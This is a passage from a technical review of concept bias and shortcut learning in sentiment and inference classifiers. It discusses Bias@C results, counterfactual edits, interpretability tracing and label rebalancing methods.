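The filter probably affected Llama 2, although most of the model's individual changes are within sampling error. Eleven of the twelve scores moved in the expected direction (comedy did not), which would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time if the concepts were independent. They aren't fully independent, because concepts from the same dataset share test reviews, but the pattern is still evidence of an effect.

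The BoolQ results may contain another kind of noise. Llama 2's Bias@C for country stayed at about −9.7 before and after filtering, and its score for history rose only from 0.82 to 2.73. But its overall label-balanced accuracy on the original data was between 68% and 73% for some of the concepts used to divide the questions, and between 79% and 80% for others. One model tested on one set of questions can't give both results, so either the test questions differed or two training runs on the same data produced models at least 6 points apart. If the training runs caused the gap, training noise is larger than most of Llama 2's changes in Bias@C.

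### GPT-3.5 with balanced and biased prompts

In a biased prompt, the labels of the four examples that mention the concept all lean one way, and the labels of the other four lean the opposite way. A balanced prompt mixes the labels in both groups. The scores below are averages over three selections of examples.

| Concept | Bias@C, balanced prompt | Bias@C, biased prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Size (shoes) | 0.95 | −2.64 |
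| Colour (shoes) | 9.46 | 10.99 |
| Style (shoes) | 11.58 | 12.56 |
| Acting (IMDB) | 3.58 | 3.99 |
| Comedy (IMDB) | 3.70 | 5.64 |
| Music (IMDB) | 6.40 | 5.45 |
| Food (Yelp) | 2.97 | 1.70 |
| Service (Yelp) | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Price (Yelp) | −0.87 | 1.17 |
| Food (CeBaB) | 0.66 | 3.24 |
| Service (CeBaB) | 0.65 | −2.77 |
| Ambiance (CeBaB) | 2.58 | 2.21 |

The changes are small. The average size of the score rose from 3.6 to 4.4 points, and no score changed by more than 3.6 points. Average Acc@C fell from 76.80% to 76.42%, and Acc@NoC from 76.37% to 75.58%. On BoolQ, the score for country moved from −1.80 to −2.90, and the score for history stayed at −3.9. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a few examples, each describing the concept in different words, aren't enough to form a strong shortcut. This is plausible because four reviews are a very small training set.

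The results for service contradict the text that describes them. Zhou and colleagues write that biased prompts turned the score for Yelp service negative, which is the expected result if the examples were negative. In their table, that score rises from 0.39 to 0.92, and the score for CeBaB service turns negative instead. The mismatch remains in the version they posted in June 2024, after the ACL conference had accepted the paper.

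Most likely, either the text names the wrong dataset or the prompts used the opposite labels from the ones described in the text. The two columns probably weren't simply swapped, because the accuracies next to the scores are about 98% for Yelp and 60% for CeBaB, as they should be. The table's headings also mark service as mostly positive in Yelp and mostly negative in CeBaB.

If the headings are right, 9 of the 12 scores moved in the direction of the prompt, by an average of 1.2 points. Chance alone would produce 9 or more about 7% of the time. If the text is right, only 7 of the 12 moved that way, and the average was 0.5 points, which is about what chance would produce. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that lopsided examples bias a prompted model, and it suggests that any bias is small for GPT-3.5.

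The scores under balanced prompts are more informative. Zhou and colleagues had not fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the shoe reviews, and the prompt linked style to neither label, yet it scored 11.58 for style, almost the same as DistilBERT's 11.56. DistilBERT's style score is one of the two main pieces of evidence for bias on original data, but it may therefore have little to do with the label imbalance in the training set. Both models may be responding to the opinion words that mark a review as mentioning style, or style reviews may be harder to classify for one label than for the other.

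GPT-3.5 may also have learned some associations in pre-training. It scored 9.46 for colour under balanced prompts, while DistilBERT scored 1.38 on the original data, so the bias seems to come from something specific to the model. Si (2023) found in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* that many interventions can change which feature a prompted model prefers, but that strong prior biases can be difficult to overcome. If GPT-3.5 already had such a bias, balancing the eight examples in its prompt would do little to reduce it.

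### Planted concepts in beer and business reviews

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, avoided the problem of texts that differ in difficulty by adding the concept themselves. One of their tests takes Yelp business reviews rated from 1 to 5 and adds an opening sentence to each, naming the country or city where the reviewer supposedly wrote it. In the training data, the chance that the sentence named a country was 0% for the lowest rating and rose by 25 percentage points with each rating, to 100% for the highest. The remaining reviews named a city. In the reversed test set, reviews with the lowest rating always named a country and those with the highest never did.

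The training and test sets had no place names in common, so a model that had only memorized names could not have applied the shortcut to the test reviews. BERT still applied it, and its macro F1 fell from 65.2 on the normal test set to 31.8 on the reversed one. This is probably the clearest published evidence that a fine-tuned model can learn a shortcut about a category and extend it to words it never saw in fine-tuning. However, the sentence had a fixed form, which must have made the cue much easier to find than scattered mentions of food.

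Zhou, Tang and colleagues' test with beer reviews is closer to concept bias. The model predicted a reviewer's rating of the beer's palate (how it feels in the mouth) on a four-level scale. They joined each palate review to a review of the beer's aroma or appearance, chosen regardless of how favourable it was. In training, the chance that the added text was about aroma rose from 0% for the lowest palate rating to 100% for the highest, and the reversed test set again had the opposite pattern. If the four ratings were equally common, a model that used only the subject of the added text would get half of the normal test reviews right and none of the reversed ones.

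In a second version, the added text was normally an aroma review with the same rating as the palate review, so a model could predict the palate rating from the aroma review. The reversed test set paired good palate reviews with bad aroma reviews and vice versa. The table gives macro F1 for both versions.

| Model | Subject as cue, normal | Subject as cue, reversed | Opinion as cue, normal | Opinion as cue, reversed |
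|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.6 | 65.8 | 90.5 | 69.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 73.9 | 72.9 | 79.7 | 77.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 77.9 | 75.9 | 78.8 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 | 70.2 | 66.7 | 44.1 |

When the subject alone was the cue, BERT lost 12.8 points and the Llama models lost between 1.0 and 1.9. This agrees with the results for DistilBERT and Llama 2 on filtered reviews. The palate reviews were again far from a ceiling, so the Llama models' small losses suggest that they relied less on the mention.

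Opinions about aroma were a stronger cue because in training they always matched the palate rating, so a model that read them perfectly didn't need the palate text. Llama 3 8B lost 22.6 points, slightly more than BERT. Zhou, Tang and colleagues suggest that better pre-training may help a model detect subtle cues, making it more susceptible to some shortcuts. That is a reasonable guess, but the models differ in too many ways to test it. This version isn't quite concept bias as defined here, because every training review mentioned aroma and only the opinion about it varied.

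Size alone did not reliably protect models against planted cues. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost more performance than the 7-billion one in at least 8 of the benchmark's 12 tests, which cover single words, synonyms and writing styles as well as concepts. When the planted cue was the word "honestly" in Yelp reviews, the larger model's macro F1 fell from 72.3 to 16.1, while the smaller model's fell by only 4.2 points. The larger model's results varied enormously between runs, which is presumably why its drop was not statistically significant, and a single run of each model could easily have given the opposite ranking.

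Three training methods designed to resist shortcuts did not solve the problem either. When the subject was the cue in the beer reviews, they lost 6.0 to 18.8 points, and two of the three lost more than ordinary BERT. Weaker links between cue and label generally led to smaller losses for both BERT and the Llama models.

### Biases that carry over to other tasks

All these experiments tested a model on the task it had learned, while Krishna and colleagues tested how fine-tuning carries over to other tasks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA on one dataset at a time, usually with 10,000 examples, and then tested it on the others. One dataset consisted of customer reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online shop, and 81.2% of the reviews were positive, 13.9% negative and 4.9% neutral. They also made a more balanced version in which 50% were negative.

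The model trained on the original Flipkart reviews classified 77.15% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 57.80% for the one trained on the balanced version and 51.45% for the model without fine-tuning. Half of the IMDB reviews are negative, which should have favored the balanced version. Both fine-tuned models called too many film reviews negative, and the one trained on the balanced version did so more often.

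Krishna and colleagues suggest that review length may be the reason. Negative reviews on Flipkart tend to be longer than positive ones, while in IMDB the two have similar lengths. A model that had learned to treat long reviews as negative would misjudge many positive film reviews, and adding more negative Flipkart reviews would strengthen that association. The explanation fits the errors, but they did not test it, for example by cutting the training reviews to equal lengths. They also propose that keeping the original label shares helps on tasks with a similar distribution. That doesn't fit this case, because the original Flipkart data is 81% positive and IMDB is 50% positive.

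On a test of toxic language, the balanced version scored 50.05%. The original version scored 49.10% according to one table and 39.10% according to another, so balancing helped by either about 1 point or about 11. A model trained on that toxicity data predicted "neutral" on Flipkart more often than one trained on IMDB. Their accuracies on Flipkart were 83.90% and 85.55%, well above the untrained model's 63.55% but only a few points above the roughly 81% that always answering "positive" would get.

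The study suggests that balancing a dataset's labels can strengthen a shortcut based on something else, and that a test on the original task would not reveal this. The study did not measure concepts, so it doesn't show whether a food shortcut learned from Yelp would appear in another task.

### Current models

Later studies of fine-tuned classifiers have mostly used small models, such as RoBERTa (Kocak and colleagues, 2025) and DistilBERT (Verma, 2026). No published study appears to report Bias@C, or a comparable measure of concept bias in text classification, for the frontier models of 2026.

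Prompted models' accuracy alone doesn't rule out a concept bias. The best prompted model in Valdes Gonzalez's comparison scored 96.5 on IMDB. If that were its accuracy both with and without a concept, Bias@C could still be as high as 14, more than DistilBERT's score for music. On Yelp, even Llama 2 got over 98% right, which would leave almost no errors in which to measure a bias. A useful study of current models would need short or ambiguous reviews that produce more errors, or would need to compare the probabilities that the models give to each label.

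## Testing whether a model uses the concept

Bias@C compares different reviews, so a classifier that ignores food can still get a high score if food complaints are harder to classify than other complaints. Showing that the mention itself matters requires the classifier's output for the same review with and without it:

effect of a mention = P(positive | review with food) − P(positive | same review without food)

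Most published evidence about concepts is less direct than this.

### How fine-tuning moves words

Zhou and colleagues suspect that labels spread through similar representations because of the clusters of size, colour and style words described earlier. To find these clusters, they ran each word through the fine-tuned DistilBERT, took the vector from the last layer, and grouped words whose vectors point in similar directions.

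Pre-training alone would probably put "teal" near "maroon", because people use them in similar sentences. Zhou and colleagues don't report the same clustering for DistilBERT before fine-tuning, so we can't tell what fine-tuning on the shoe reviews changed. The clustering also doesn't show whether colour affects the labels the model predicts. DistilBERT had a Bias@C of 1.38 for colour and 11.56 for style, and Zhou and colleagues don't connect the clusters with this difference.

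Chew and colleagues compared a model before and after fine-tuning. In their filtered Amazon reviews, every review containing "book" was labelled positive and every review containing "movie" was labelled negative. They ran each word in RoBERTa's vocabulary through the network and found the words with the most similar vectors. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "baffled", "flawed" and "disappointing", while "book" had moved close to "perfect" and "remarkable". The words moved in the same way, but less strongly, when only 80% or 90% of the reviews containing each word had its usual label.

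They turned this movement into a score for each word:

spurious score = average over i of |f(old neighbour i) − f(new neighbour i)|

Here f is the probability that a reference model trained on unfiltered reviews gives the positive label, and the average is over the 100 nearest neighbours. If every old neighbour had a probability of 50% and every new one 5%, the score would be 45 points. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones.

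The score for "film" was 0.03 after either kind of training, although "film" was among the closest neighbours of "movie" before fine-tuning. If labels spread through similar representations, its score should have moved with that of "movie". This result doesn't refute the idea, because the filter removed only reviews with the words "book" and "movie". The remaining reviews presumably used "film" with both labels, which would have kept its score from moving. A filter on a whole concept leaves no such counterexamples. Still, the result shows that a network can learn a strong shortcut for one word without applying it to a near-synonym.

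For data without planted cues, Chew and colleagues had no unbiased reference model, so they used the fine-tuned model itself as f. On SST-2, a set of short film-review phrases, human annotators judged 6 of the 10 highest-scoring words to be spurious, and 53% of the top 50. For Amazon reviews, the figures were 5 of 10 and 40%. The method may therefore be useful for finding words that could be spurious, but the annotators' judgements are also debatable. They judged "not" to be spurious in film reviews, and "average" and "flashy" in Amazon reviews, though all three words can help express a verdict.

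### Why movement does not establish use

Chew and colleagues concluded that keeping words in place should prevent the shortcut, and tried four ways to do this. One freezes the pre-trained network and trains only the output layer. Another also freezes the network but trains some added input vectors, known as continuous prompts. The other two train every weight but add a penalty to the loss, either for changing the words' vectors or for changing the weights themselves:

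penalty on vectors = λ × sum over words of the cosine distance between new and original vector

penalty on weights = λ × sum over weights of (new weight − original weight)²

The penalty strength, λ, is 15,000. The table also includes deep feature reweighting, which fine-tunes on the biased data and then retrains only the output layer on unfiltered data.

| Training | Spurious score of "movie" | Accuracy on filtered reviews | Accuracy on unfiltered reviews with "book" or "movie" |
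|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.4 | 95.7 | 53.3 |
| Frozen network | 0 | 89.5 | 77.3 |
| Frozen network, added vectors | 0 | 94.2 | 92.9 |
| Penalty on vectors | 2.28 | 92.9 | 85.7 |
| Penalty on weights | 4.83 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, new output layer | 67.4 | 93.4 | 88.9 |
| Fine-tuning on unfiltered reviews | 0.09 | 94.8 | 95.6 |

All four methods made the classifier much more robust, which gives the explanation some support. But word vectors can't move in the frozen network, and its accuracy was still 12.2 points lower on the unfiltered reviews. The model trained on unfiltered reviews did slightly better on them than on the filtered ones, so the unfiltered reviews aren't inherently harder. The output layer must therefore have learned much of the shortcut from the original vectors.

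Retraining only the output layer doesn't change the network below it, so "movie" stays among the negative words and its score is still 67.4 (a figure inferred from the method, since Chew and colleagues don't list it separately). Accuracy nevertheless rose from 53.3% to 88.9%, so the classifier had mostly stopped using the distortion, although it was still there. The retraining used all the unfiltered data, but 5% of it was enough to reach 83.1%.

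A cluster of food words near "delicious" would be a reason to test a classifier for concept bias, but it wouldn't prove that the classifier has this bias. The penalties also rely on the pre-trained network being a safe reference. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties can't correct associations the network already learned from ordinary text.

### Masking words in the training data

If a shortcut depends on particular words, masking those words during training should weaken it. Zhou and colleagues tested this by masking the ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) for each concept. The table shows the results for DistilBERT.

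| Concept | Bias@C, original data | Bias@C, ten words masked |
|---|---|---|
| Size (shoes) | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| Colour (shoes) | 1.38 | 5.94 |
| Style (shoes) | 11.56 | 10.29 |
| Acting (IMDB) | 3.70 | 4.75 |
| Comedy (IMDB) | 2.51 | 1.08 |
| Music (IMDB) | 12.07 | 8.28 |
| Food (Yelp) | 3.42 | 2.02 |
| Service (Yelp) | 2.44 | 1.02 |

The average fell only from 4.90 to 4.41. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a concept shortcut isn't equivalent to a shortcut on a few words. That may well be true, but a test with ten words can't show it, mainly because of how PMI ranks words. The formula can be rewritten as:

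PMI(word, concept) = log [ P(concept | word) / P(concept) ]

A word gets the highest possible value, log [1 / P(concept)], if it occurs only in reviews that mention the concept, even if it occurs in just three of them. "Black" might appear in thousands of reviews that mention colour, but a few reviews that use it in another sense would put it below a rare word like "greenish". The ten colour words include "white" but not "black", "brown", "red" or "blue", and the ten size words include "9m", "8w" and "7-75" but not "large", "tight" or "size". Masking the words on these lists therefore leaves most mentions of the concept intact.

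The individual changes are also hard to interpret. The fall for music is in the intended direction, but the model trained on reviews filtered to strengthen the link between music and praise scored almost the same, at 8.25, so the original 12.07 was probably high by chance. The rise for colour is about two standard errors, using the sampling errors estimated earlier. Among eight comparisons, at least one change that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time, even before allowing for differences between training runs.

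Masking could conceivably make a bias worse, because it replaces "taupe", "maroon" and "teal" with the same symbol, which then marks colour reviews more consistently than any of the words did. This would matter mainly if the test reviews were masked too, and Zhou and colleagues don't specify whether they were.

For Llama 2, the average size of the score over ten review concepts fell from 4.2 to 3.0. On BoolQ, the set of yes/no questions, masking moved Llama 2's score for history from 0.82 to −7.73. Hiding a few history words should not create a bias against the answer "yes", so this again suggests that much of the variation comes from retraining.

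A more informative version would mask the 10, 100 and 1,000 most common words for a concept and compare each result with that of masking equally common but unrelated words. If the bias persisted until nearly all the concept's words were masked, ten words would have been too few. To test for a shortcut that goes beyond individual words, researchers could leave some dishes out of the training reviews and test the model on complaints about them, much as Zhou, Tang and colleagues did with place names.

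### Editing an opinion or removing a subject

Editing the test reviews comes closer to the comparison at the start of this section. The largest collection of such edits is *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), the restaurant dataset that Zhou and colleagues used for three of their concepts. Its creators started with 2,299 OpenTable reviews and paid people to rewrite them as if one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different, which produced 15,089 texts in all. Five people then labelled each text's opinion on each aspect as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the whole review from one to five stars. According to *MCCE* (2024), which uses CEBaB to test a method of explaining classifiers, CEBaB was the only known dataset with approximate counterfactual texts that people had verified.

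For each pair, Abraham and colleagues subtract the classifier's output for the original from its output for the edited text:

effect of an edit = output(edited review) − output(original review)

The model outputs five probabilities, one per star rating. Averaging the change in these probabilities over many pairs of original and edited reviews gives the effect of a type of edit. This effect depends on what the editor changed. Some edits turn praise of the food into a complaint, while others remove the opinion about food, which changes the label for food to "unknown".

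Only removing a concept from the text can reveal concept bias. Abraham and colleagues illustrate their dataset with a toy review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", rated 4 stars. The rating falls to 2 if the lobster is terrible and to 3 if the review leaves out the lobster. Suppose a classifier scores opinions correctly but adds half a star whenever a review mentions food. It would predict 4.5, 2.5 and 3 for the three versions. Changing the lobster from excellent to terrible lowers both the rating and the prediction by 2 stars, which hides the bias. Removing the lobster reveals it, because the prediction falls by 1.5 stars while the rating falls by only 1.

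| Edit | Change in human rating | Change in prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise of food becomes a complaint | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Praise of food removed | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Complaint about food removed | +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

When praise becomes a complaint, both versions mention food, so the extra half star cancels out. The classifier's rating should change, and the size of the change shows how sensitive it is to opinions about food. The two removals reveal the bias only after we subtract the change in the human rating, because removing an opinion can legitimately change the rating.

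The test needs to remove both praise and complaints. A classifier that merely gives too little weight to opinions about food might predict 3.5 when a review praises the food, 2.5 when it complains about the food, and 3 when it doesn't mention food. The original prediction minus the prediction after removal would then be +0.5 for praise and −0.5 for complaints, which average to zero. An average well away from zero would suggest that the mention of food itself affects the prediction.

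Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB to check methods that explain a classifier's predictions, but it also contains the texts and human ratings for this calculation. Its labels complicate the calculation because "unknown" means that a text expresses no opinion on the food, so "we had the soup" could count as unknown even though it mentions food. A strict test of concept bias would add a neutral mention like this to a review, or replace one subject with another while keeping the opinion, as in changing "the steak was a disappointment" to "the parcel was a disappointment". Neither edit should change the prediction, so any consistent change would count as bias.

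In the original benchmark, most of the explanation methods that Abraham and colleagues tested did no better than a simple baseline, which estimates the effect of an edit by finding a different review with the desired combination of opinions. Several of the methods tested look for a direction in the network's internal space that corresponds to the concept. Finding such a direction evidently doesn't guarantee a good estimate of how the concept affects the output.

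### Predicting the effect of an edit

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, used the edited reviews to train a model that predicts a classifier's output for an edited review without needing the edited text. This proxy starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to match its output on ordinary reviews. It also learns to take a review plus a marker that means, for example, "food: unknown", and predict the classifier's output for the version in which a person removed the opinion about food.

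In a second version, the instruction is a change to the proxy's internal state. Wu and colleagues reserve a block of that state for each concept (192 numbers in BERT). To simulate removing the food opinion from a review, they replace its food block with one from a review that has no food opinion while the proxy processes the original text, and train the proxy to give the right output. This forces the proxy to store the information about food that affects its output in that block.

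For BERT, both versions of the proxy reduced the average distance between the predicted and actual change in the five probabilities to 0.45, from 0.74 with the best earlier method. Moving all the probability from one star rating to another would be a change of √2, or about 1.41, so an error of 0.45 is still far too large to detect a bias of a few percentage points. When edited reviews exist, running the classifier on them measures its response directly, so a proxy is more useful for explaining individual predictions where no edit is available.

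The second version's blocks also show which words affect the prediction through each concept. In one example, the service block correctly highlighted "friendly" and "waiter" but wrongly highlighted "delicious". Wu and colleagues suggest that such errors could help with debugging. However, it would be hard to apply these findings to the original classifier, because the training was designed to reorganise the proxy's internal state.

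Wu and colleagues also had GPT-3 write the edited reviews and ran the classifier on them. When GPT-3's prompt included human edits as examples, this method generally did only slightly worse than the best proxy. Language models can therefore do much of the editing, which makes larger tests practical.

### From suspected patterns to tested ones

Ravuru and Srivastava automated the whole process in UNMASK, from proposing shortcuts to testing them. Their main experiment used 5,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, the dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The method works as follows:

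1. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o repairs it if necessary. The program also removes near-duplicates.
3. A statistical test keeps patterns associated with a label in one part of the data, provided that the association also holds in a separate part with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. A ranking then selects the top ten.
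4. The screening test described earlier removes patterns that the classifier shows no sign of relying on.
5. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the label still holds.
6. The classifier processes both versions. A pattern counts as exploited if its removal lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

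On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 reached the statistical test. BERT exploited nine of the final ten patterns and RoBERTa exploited six. These results were the same in all three training runs. The table shows some of the patterns, with changes in probability that appear to be BERT's.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change after removal | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
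| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| More than half the words shared | Follows | 3.18 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Words like "there" or "is" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

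These results agree with older findings that models trained on MNLI rely on negation and shared words. They also show that two models can respond differently to the same imbalance, which no count of the training data would reveal.

The verdict in the last row is stronger than the evidence supports. Removing that pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, more than removing some patterns that passed did, but only 27 different examples had usable edits. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. They still consider the result consistent with no exploitation, but "undecided" would be a better description.

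The positive results depend on the quality of the edits. When a person checked 50 of the rewritten MNLI pairs, 45 clearly kept the correct label. In the other five, the rewrite had softened the meaning, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of all edits changed the correct label, and the classifier rightly lowered its probability by 80 points on those, the average change would be −8 points even if the classifier used no shortcut. That is about the same as the result for negation. The problem may be smaller, since all 50 edits are acceptable on a more lenient reading. A useful control would be to rewrite the same sentences just as heavily while leaving the pattern in place.

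Removing shared words means replacing them with synonyms, and a classifier may then be less sure that one sentence follows from the other because the paraphrase is harder to recognise. Shared words are often necessary evidence, as Joshi and colleagues argued, so a classifier should make some use of them.

### Opinion words on sentiment data

UNMASK found no exploited patterns in sentiment data, but this does not necessarily contradict Zhou and colleagues, because none of the patterns it selected concerns acting, music or any other subject of a film review. It selected ten patterns each for IMDB and SST-2, and the code for all twenty looks for words or phrases that express a judgement. One IMDB pattern looks for "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful", and another for "stupid", "crap", "sucks" or "terrible". The SST-2 patterns include "best", "terrific" and "perfect", as well as "not enough"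 and "too much".

Removing these sentiment words while keeping the sentiment changed BERT's probabilities by an average of only 0.7 points on IMDB and 0.3 on SST-2, so BERT didn't depend on those exact words. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result because the task measures sentiment, which is why sentiment words correlate with the label.

The experiment therefore does not test Zhou and colleagues' claim. UNMASK can't test a topic directly, but a list of words can approximate one. Ravuru and Srivastava's results on toxic comments come closer to concept bias, because six of the ten selected patterns were lists of words for religious, racial or sexual identities. Removing religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points, and removing racial or ethnic identifiers lowered it by about 49.

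Those numbers overstate the effect of mentioning a group, because the editor removed all the patterns it found in a comment at once. If a comment contained both a religious word and an insult, the editor removed both, and removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, at 67 points. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, BERT still exploited nine of the ten, including all six identity patterns. That is good evidence that mentioning a group affected the prediction. Some of the change may be justified, though, because a comment that attacks a religious group becomes milder without the mention of the group, even if it remains toxic.

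To apply the same method to food, researchers could replace the line of code with a language model that marks whether a review mentions food. The check would no longer be exact, and the language model's mistakes would carry over into the edits. But researchers could test the concept itself, using edits that change a review's subject but keep its opinion.

### Tracing a shortcut inside the network

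Text edits show that a cue changes a prediction but not how the network processes the cue. Eshuijs and colleagues traced this processing for actors' names they had planted in film reviews. For this part of the study, about 72 of nearly 25,000 training reviews contained the name that was always paired with a negative label.

The GPT-2 model that Eshuijs and colleagues trained consists mainly of attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position. The team used path patching to find which of these components mattered. They ran a positive review through the model with the planted name, then with a random name of the same length and gender. They then replaced the internal signals in the first run with those from the second, one component at a time. If replacing a component's signal changed the gap between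 the scores for the two labels, that component was helping to carry the shortcut.

A few attention heads near the end of the network had the largest direct effect, especially one that attended more to the planted name than to random names. These heads got their information mainly from MLP layers, and the first of these layers seemed especially important. Eshuijs and colleagues infer that the MLP retrieves features associated with the name, and that the heads later use these features to shift the prediction towards one label.

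The researchers then tested whether this route was enough to produce the shortcut. They used reviews that contained a random name, but inserted the signals that the planted name had produced along the route.

| Reviews | Random name | Planted name | Random name with planted signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 83.1% | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Negative | 72.2% | 88.8% | 83.6% |

The inserted signals reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews and 69% of the gain on negative ones. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the concept than a cluster of similar words would be, because changing the internal signals changed the predictions. Other signals in the model must have produced the rest of the effect.

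A name is a convenient cue for such an experiment because it has a fixed wording and a known position, whereas food can appear anywhere in a review, in many different words. Pairs like "the steak was a disappointment" and "the parcel was a disappointment" would make a similar experiment possible for food. If the same heads carried the effect of "steak", "soup" and dishes that never appeared in the fine-tuning data, that would be direct evidence that the network had learned a shortcut about food as a subject. If different heads carried the effect of each dish, that would suggest a collection of word-level shortcuts, even if Bias@C were the same.

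## Reducing concept bias in classifiers

When uneven labels cause a concept bias, the obvious remedy is to balance the labels and retrain the classifier. Zhou and colleagues tried this in two ways, by deleting reviews and by generating new ones. Later methods leave the training texts unchanged and adjust either the network's representation of them or each text's weight in training.

### Deleting praise or adding complaints

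Downsampling randomly deletes majority-label texts that mention the concept until the remaining texts that mention it are evenly split between labels. It requires a concept label for every training text but no new texts. In the 1,000-review example, 320 of the 400 food reviews are positive, so downsampling would delete 240 of them, almost a quarter of the dataset.

Upsampling keeps every review and adds texts with the minority label. The example needs 240 more negative food reviews, which the method of Zhou and colleagues would produce as follows:

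1. Select 240 negative reviews that don't mention food.
2. For each one, show GPT-3.5 five reviews that mention food and five that don't, and ask it to insert the concept while keeping the sentiment.
3. Add the edited copy to the training set with the same label, next to the unedited review.

In one Yelp example, a disappointed visitor complains about a zoo's unclear signs and borrowed exhibits. GPT-3.5 kept the text and added "The food options consisted of a small cafe with limited choices." The training set then contains the same complaint with and without a mention of food, both labeled negative. Such a pair contradicts the rule "food means positive" more directly than an unrelated complaint about food would.

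The method is cheap. The researchers spent about $300 on GPT-3.5 for the whole study, including the concept labels and the prompting experiments. But they rebalanced one concept at a time and trained a separate model for each, so they didn't test whether the method can reduce several biases in one model at once.

Balancing the food reviews weakens the link between food and praise in the example but does not remove it.

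| Training set | Food, positive | Food, negative | No food, positive | No food, negative | Total | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 320 | 80 | 180 | 420 | 1,000 | 9.3 |
| Downsampled | 80 | 80 | 180 | 420 | 760 | 2.3 |
| Upsampled | 320 | 320 | 180 | 420 | 1,240 | 2.3 |
| Upsampled, other complaints cut to 180 | 320 | 320 | 180 | 180 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

After either method, half the food reviews are positive, compared with 30% of the others, so a mention of food still makes a positive label more likely. The earlier naive Bayes classifier would now get the steak complaint right, with odds of 1 to 3. It would still get the praise for the airport wrong, with odds of 6 to 7, because the counts for reviews without food haven't changed. Removing the link entirely requires the same label shares in both groups, as in the last row. How much of this problem remained in the real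 datasets depends on the label shares of texts without the concept, which Zhou and colleagues don't report.

### Results of rebalancing

The table gives DistilBERT's Bias@C for the eight review concepts that originally scored above 1 point.

| Concept | Original | Downsampled | Upsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (shoes) | 2.11 | 2.25 | 1.20 |
| Colour (shoes) | 1.38 | 2.54 | 2.06 |
| Style (shoes) | 11.56 | 9.79 | 9.16 |
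| Acting (IMDB) | 3.70 | 2.04 | 1.87 |
| Comedy (IMDB) | 2.51 | −0.37 | −0.32 |
| Music (IMDB) | 12.07 | 7.71 | 4.05 |
| Food (Yelp) | 3.42 | −0.88 | 2.86 |
| Service (Yelp) | 2.44 | 1.57 | 0.39 |

Zhou and colleagues report that the average size of the score fell from 4.90 to 3.43 with downsampling and to 2.74 with upsampling, though the downsampling scores in their table average 3.39. Colour was the exception with upsampling, as its score rose from 1.38 to 2.06.

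Almost half of the improvement from upsampling comes from music, whose original score was probably high by chance. Without music, the averages are 3.87 for the original data, 2.78 after downsampling and 2.55 after upsampling. The improvement is then smaller, and the two methods perform almost equally well.

Choosing concepts with high scores would also produce some decline by itself. Suppose a classifier has no true bias and its score has a standard error of 1.9 points, as estimated earlier for IMDB. Scores more than 1 point from zero would have an average size of about 2.2 points. If researchers measured those concepts again with a retrained model and fresh test reviews, the average size would fall to about 1.5. The drop should be smaller when both models classify the same test reviews, but only retraining on the original data would show how large it is. Because of noise, even eight unbiased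 classifiers would have an average score size of about 1.3 points, given the standard errors estimated earlier.

For Llama 2, the average size of the bias score over ten concepts fell from 4.19 to 3.91 with downsampling and to 2.90 with upsampling. Masking ten words per concept did almost as well as upsampling, at 2.98. But the score for music rose from 5.35 to 8.56 with downsampling and to 8.01 with upsampling. The rise with upsampling is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be noise, but it doesn't suggest that upsampling reliably reduces bias.

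The results give some reason to prefer upsampling to downsampling. Across both models, upsampling left the smaller bias in 16 of 18 comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, but such an uneven split is unlikely to be due to chance. The BoolQ results are less clear. DistilBERT's score for history went from 5.21 to −8.95 with downsampling and −0.85 with upsampling, while its score for country went from −1.22 to 4.84 with downsampling and 2.45 with upsampling. Both methods therefore left a larger bias for country than the original data did.

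Upsampling also raised DistilBERT's average Acc@C from 79.24% to 80.38%, with little change in Acc@NoC. Downsampling lowered DistilBERT's accuracy in 9 of 16 comparisons, from which Zhou and colleagues conclude that it harms accuracy. On average, though, the model's accuracy rose slightly on texts with the concept and stayed about the same on texts without it. The effect of losing data is clearer in CeBaB, the smallest set of reviews. Downsampling CeBaB for the food concept lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 75.57% to 71.09% on reviews that mention food and from 74.01% to 68.86% on the rest.

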